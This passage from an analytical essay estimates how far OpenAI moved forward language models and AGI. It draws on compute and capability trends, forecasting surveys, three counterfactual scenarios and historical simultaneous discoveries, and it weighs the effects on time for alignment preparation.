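It probably caused less than that. Nvidia would have sold the H100 anyway, and another company might have released a popular chatbot within months. Much of the new hardware also never reached the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that these labs still don't use most of the world's AI compute, which may explain why their training runs did not start growing faster in 2023.

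Spending on AI has kept rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Companies would be unlikely to invest this much in a technology without customers, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had to be the company that attracted the first ones.

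### Trends in what AI can do

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They found that the rate of progress at the frontier nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They treat this acceleration as possible but unproven. Their method also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none.

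METR, a research group that tests AI agents, uses a different measure. It records how long human experts take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimates that this length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks, since an older set gave 165 and 109 days for the two later periods. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because its current set has too few long tasks.

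Neither result fits well with the release of ChatGPT, which came out 17 months before April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a better candidate for an OpenAI effect. OpenAI introduced the first ones in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI's capability index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek released their own reasoning models within about four months, but they might have taken longer if they hadn't seen OpenAI's first.

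### Why the trends can't settle the question

The first three models in METR's trend are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, all from OpenAI. Because OpenAI's models helped to create the trend, its smoothness can't show what would have happened without OpenAI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the length of tasks AI models can do doubles every seven months once companies start scaling up language models, and that OpenAI made them start two years sooner. On a logarithmic chart, progress would follow a straight line with the same slope with or without OpenAI, but at any given date, models in the world with OpenAI could do tasks about eleven times as long. Someone who could see only one of the charts couldn't detect the two-year head start.

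A break in a trend is also weak evidence of OpenAI's effect, because several things usually happen at once. OpenAI launched within a few months of AlphaGo, and ChatGPT came out within a few months of the H100. Companies would also have gained new methods and cheaper chips at some point, whatever OpenAI did.

The gap between laboratories roughly indicates how much one of them adds at a given moment. In late 2025 the ten most capable models that Ho and colleagues ranked were within about 0.2 units of one another, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, other laboratories would have needed about four months to replace the best model if it had disappeared. But by then OpenAI's rivals had spent years learning from its work, so the 2025 gap is weak evidence of how long they would have taken to reach the same level without OpenAI.

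### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

People often cite the sudden change in AGI forecasts as a sign of acceleration. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, says their forecast for human-level AI moved by only about a year between its 2016 and 2022 surveys. In October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, 2,778 researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this was 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast.

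The same researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do every job by 2116, compared with 2164 in the previous survey. That is 69 years later than their date for AI being able to do every task. A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so the gap shows how heavily the answers depend on the wording.

Metaculus continuously updates its forecast of when developers will announce a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can do several things a college graduate finds easy, such as the math section of the SAT. The first and seventh rows of the table come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The second through fourth come from comments under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). The October 2022 figure comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the December figure from the blog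 New Savanna (2022), and the latest from Metaculus.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI expected | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| April 2022 | 2036 | DALL-E 2, PaLM, Chinchilla |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | |
| December 9, 2022 | October 2027 | ChatGPT |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | GPT-4 |
| 2026 | September 2027 | |

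The forecast fell by 19 years in the year before ChatGPT and by no more than about a year in the weeks around its release. Alexander attributed a drop in April 2022 to DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, according to New Savanna. Only DALL-E 2 was OpenAI's, though the other two followed the approach that GPT-3 had pioneered. The swings in 2020 deserve less weight because the question started with only about 20 forecasters.

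In 2026 informed people still disagree by decades. Metaculus's harder question about general AI requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a car and pass as human in a two-hour test. The median forecast is November 2030, and the middle half of the forecasts runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming that AGI comes before 2100. Its strict definition requires AI to beat most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

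At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in 2027 a company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones if it could have only one. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

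### Earlier arrival and corrected belief

A forecast can change because AGI has come closer or because the forecaster was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2021 expected AGI in 2047 when AI was really on course to reach it in 2032. OpenAI then brings it forward to 2030, and the forecaster, after seeing ChatGPT, changes the forecast to 2030. The forecast is now 17 years earlier, though OpenAI sped up AGI by only two years.

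*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives an example of how large forecasting errors can be. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. The researchers had misjudged how close a solution was, and hardly anyone would attribute the 28-year difference to something that happened in those 21 months.

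The drop in AGI forecasts after 2021 was probably mostly a correction of this kind. Some of it may reflect real acceleration, since forecasters could see that investors were about to spend far more on AI. But the size of the drop doesn't even set an upper limit on OpenAI's effect, because forecasters who had been too optimistic could leave their dates unchanged while AGI came closer.

### An estimate under three counterfactuals

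Since neither trends nor forecasts measure OpenAI's effect, any figure has to come from assumptions about what other people would have done. Here are three possibilities for a world without OpenAI:

- Another group scales up language models within a year of when OpenAI did.
- Google builds large language models but keeps them private, and the rest of the field starts two or three years late.
- Scaling stays unfashionable, and nobody builds anything like GPT-3 for five years.

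The first adjustment is for displacement, because without OpenAI its researchers would have worked elsewhere. If another group was about to scale up language models, many of them would have joined it, so displacement might cancel between half and all of the delay. If Google was keeping its models private, the researchers could still have worked on them there, but with less outside money and no rival, so a quarter to a half seems reasonable. If scaling was unfashionable, few managers would have paid for their experiments, so displacement might cancel at most a quarter of the delay.

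A company that starts late can also buy cheaper hardware. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If it grew equally fast before then, a company that started two years late could buy 2.2 times as much compute with the same money. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, so a 2.2-fold increase equals about six months of growth. Cheaper chips would therefore offset about a quarter of any remaining delay.

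The table is illustrative, and different assumptions could easily change the answers. The last column uses Metaculus' median of November 2030 as the date of AGI in the actual world.

| Counterfactual | Delay to language models | Left after displacement | Left after cheaper hardware | AGI without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group within a year | up to 1 year | 0 to 6 months | 0 to 5 months | November 2030 to April 2031 |
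| Google keeps them private | 2 to 3 years | 12 to 27 months | 9 to 20 months | August 2031 to July 2032 |
| Scaling stays unfashionable | 5 years | 45 to 60 months | 34 to 45 months | September 2033 to August 2034 |

The dates of other companies' models suggested a delay of about two years without OpenAI's language research, and that fits the middle row best. The five-year delay is hard to believe, partly because the experiment would have become so cheap. If GPT-3's compute cost $5 million in 2020, the same compute would have cost about $700,000 by 2025 at this rate of improvement. A start-up or a wealthy university could then have tried it without having to persuade anyone that scaling was the future.

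The table's middle row may overstate how much earlier AGI would come, because Google might have kept improving its private models anyway. In that case, people outside Google would have had less warning.

The largest uncertainty in the calculation is algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out, so five times the compute and six times the efficiency amount to thirtyfold progress a year.

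If researchers would have found all these efficiencies on schedule without OpenAI, a company starting two years late would have both the efficiencies and cheaper chips, and could make up about 15 of the 24 months. If the search for efficiencies would also have started two years late, cheaper chips would let the company make up only about three months, because they would be a smaller part of total progress. The true figure is probably in between, since some improvements came from work on images and translation, while others required experiments on large language models.

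The table leaves out the surge in chip sales after ChatGPT. Adding a year for it would partly double-count time, because in each of these worlds investors would probably have rushed in when the first popular chatbot appeared. The surge would be a separate effect only if Google or another company had waited longer than OpenAI did to turn its models into a product.

### Whether AGI's date moved with language models

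All three estimates assume that a delay in language models would also delay AGI. People questioned this assumption in a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI. The timing of AGI might have little to do with language models, AGI might always follow them by a fairly predictable number of years, or the gap might vary, so that OpenAI could have lengthened or shortened it. One participant thought a predictable gap was closest to the truth, because language models are impressive and useful enough to drive the development of AGI. The investment that followed ChatGPT supports this.

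Suppose, with invented numbers, that large language models arrived in 2020, that they would have arrived in 2022 without OpenAI, and that AGI will arrive in 2030.

| Assumption | AGI without OpenAI | Years with language models before AGI, without OpenAI | With OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI's date is independent of language models | 2030 | 8 | 10 |
| The gap is fixed | 2032 | 10 | 10 |
| Cheaper hardware makes up a quarter of the delay | mid-2031 | 9.5 | 10 |

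The last column matters because of an argument in the same discussion that most alignment research done before anyone understood language models would have turned out to be a dead end. On this view, useful preparation starts when researchers can make real technical progress on the kind of AI that will become dangerous. OpenAI would then have taken no useful time from alignment researchers if the gap is fixed, and would have given them extra time in the other two cases.

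The argument should give some weight to the years before language models, when useful preparation was already possible. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Governments could also have used those years to hire experts and agree on rules. Without OpenAI, language models would arrive two years later, and cheaper hardware would then shorten the time from language models to AGI by half a year. In that case, OpenAI hurt preparation overall if a year before language models is worth more than a quarter as much as a year after them, and helped if it is worth less.

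OpenAI may also have shortened the time between 2022 and AGI by attracting investment sooner. Without ChatGPT, alignment researchers might have had more time to work with language models before AGI, including the late years that defenders of an early start consider most valuable.

### Simultaneous discovery

Different people often make the same discovery independently, so anyone who thinks OpenAI was indispensable has to explain why its discoveries would be an exception. In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They thought inventions and discoveries became almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge existed and enough able people were looking.

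OpenAI's early language research fits this pattern. Baidu's researchers published scaling curves before OpenAI did, and two other groups had methods similar to GPT-1's the year it came out. This is good evidence that someone else would have thought of scaling up language models.

Simultaneous discovery is much weaker evidence that others would have made the same advances soon than that they would have made them eventually. Newton worked out his version of calculus in the 1660s, about ten years before Leibniz. Darwin wrote a long essay on natural selection in 1844, and Wallace reached the same theory in 1858. Historians call these simultaneous discoveries, but the gaps of about 10 and 14 years are longer than any of the delays in the three counterfactuals. AI researchers share their work much faster than naturalists did in the 1840s, so the gaps in AI are probably shorter.

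Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's can make duplication look more common than it is, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. They can also understate how often someone else would have made a discovery, because people stop looking for it once it's published. After OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, nobody could independently discover that a model of that size would learn from examples in its prompt, so the lack of a second discoverer doesn't show that nobody else would have found this.

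Ideas sometimes go unused for years. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until three botanists reported similar results in 1900. Baidu likewise had scaling curves in 2017 but did not use them to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. If OpenAI was hard to replace, it was probably because it was willing to bet so much of its money on an idea that others already had. Several other companies could have afforded the same bet in 2020. For OpenAI's absence to have delayed AGI by long, their managers would have had to keep refusing that bet even as the price fell every year.
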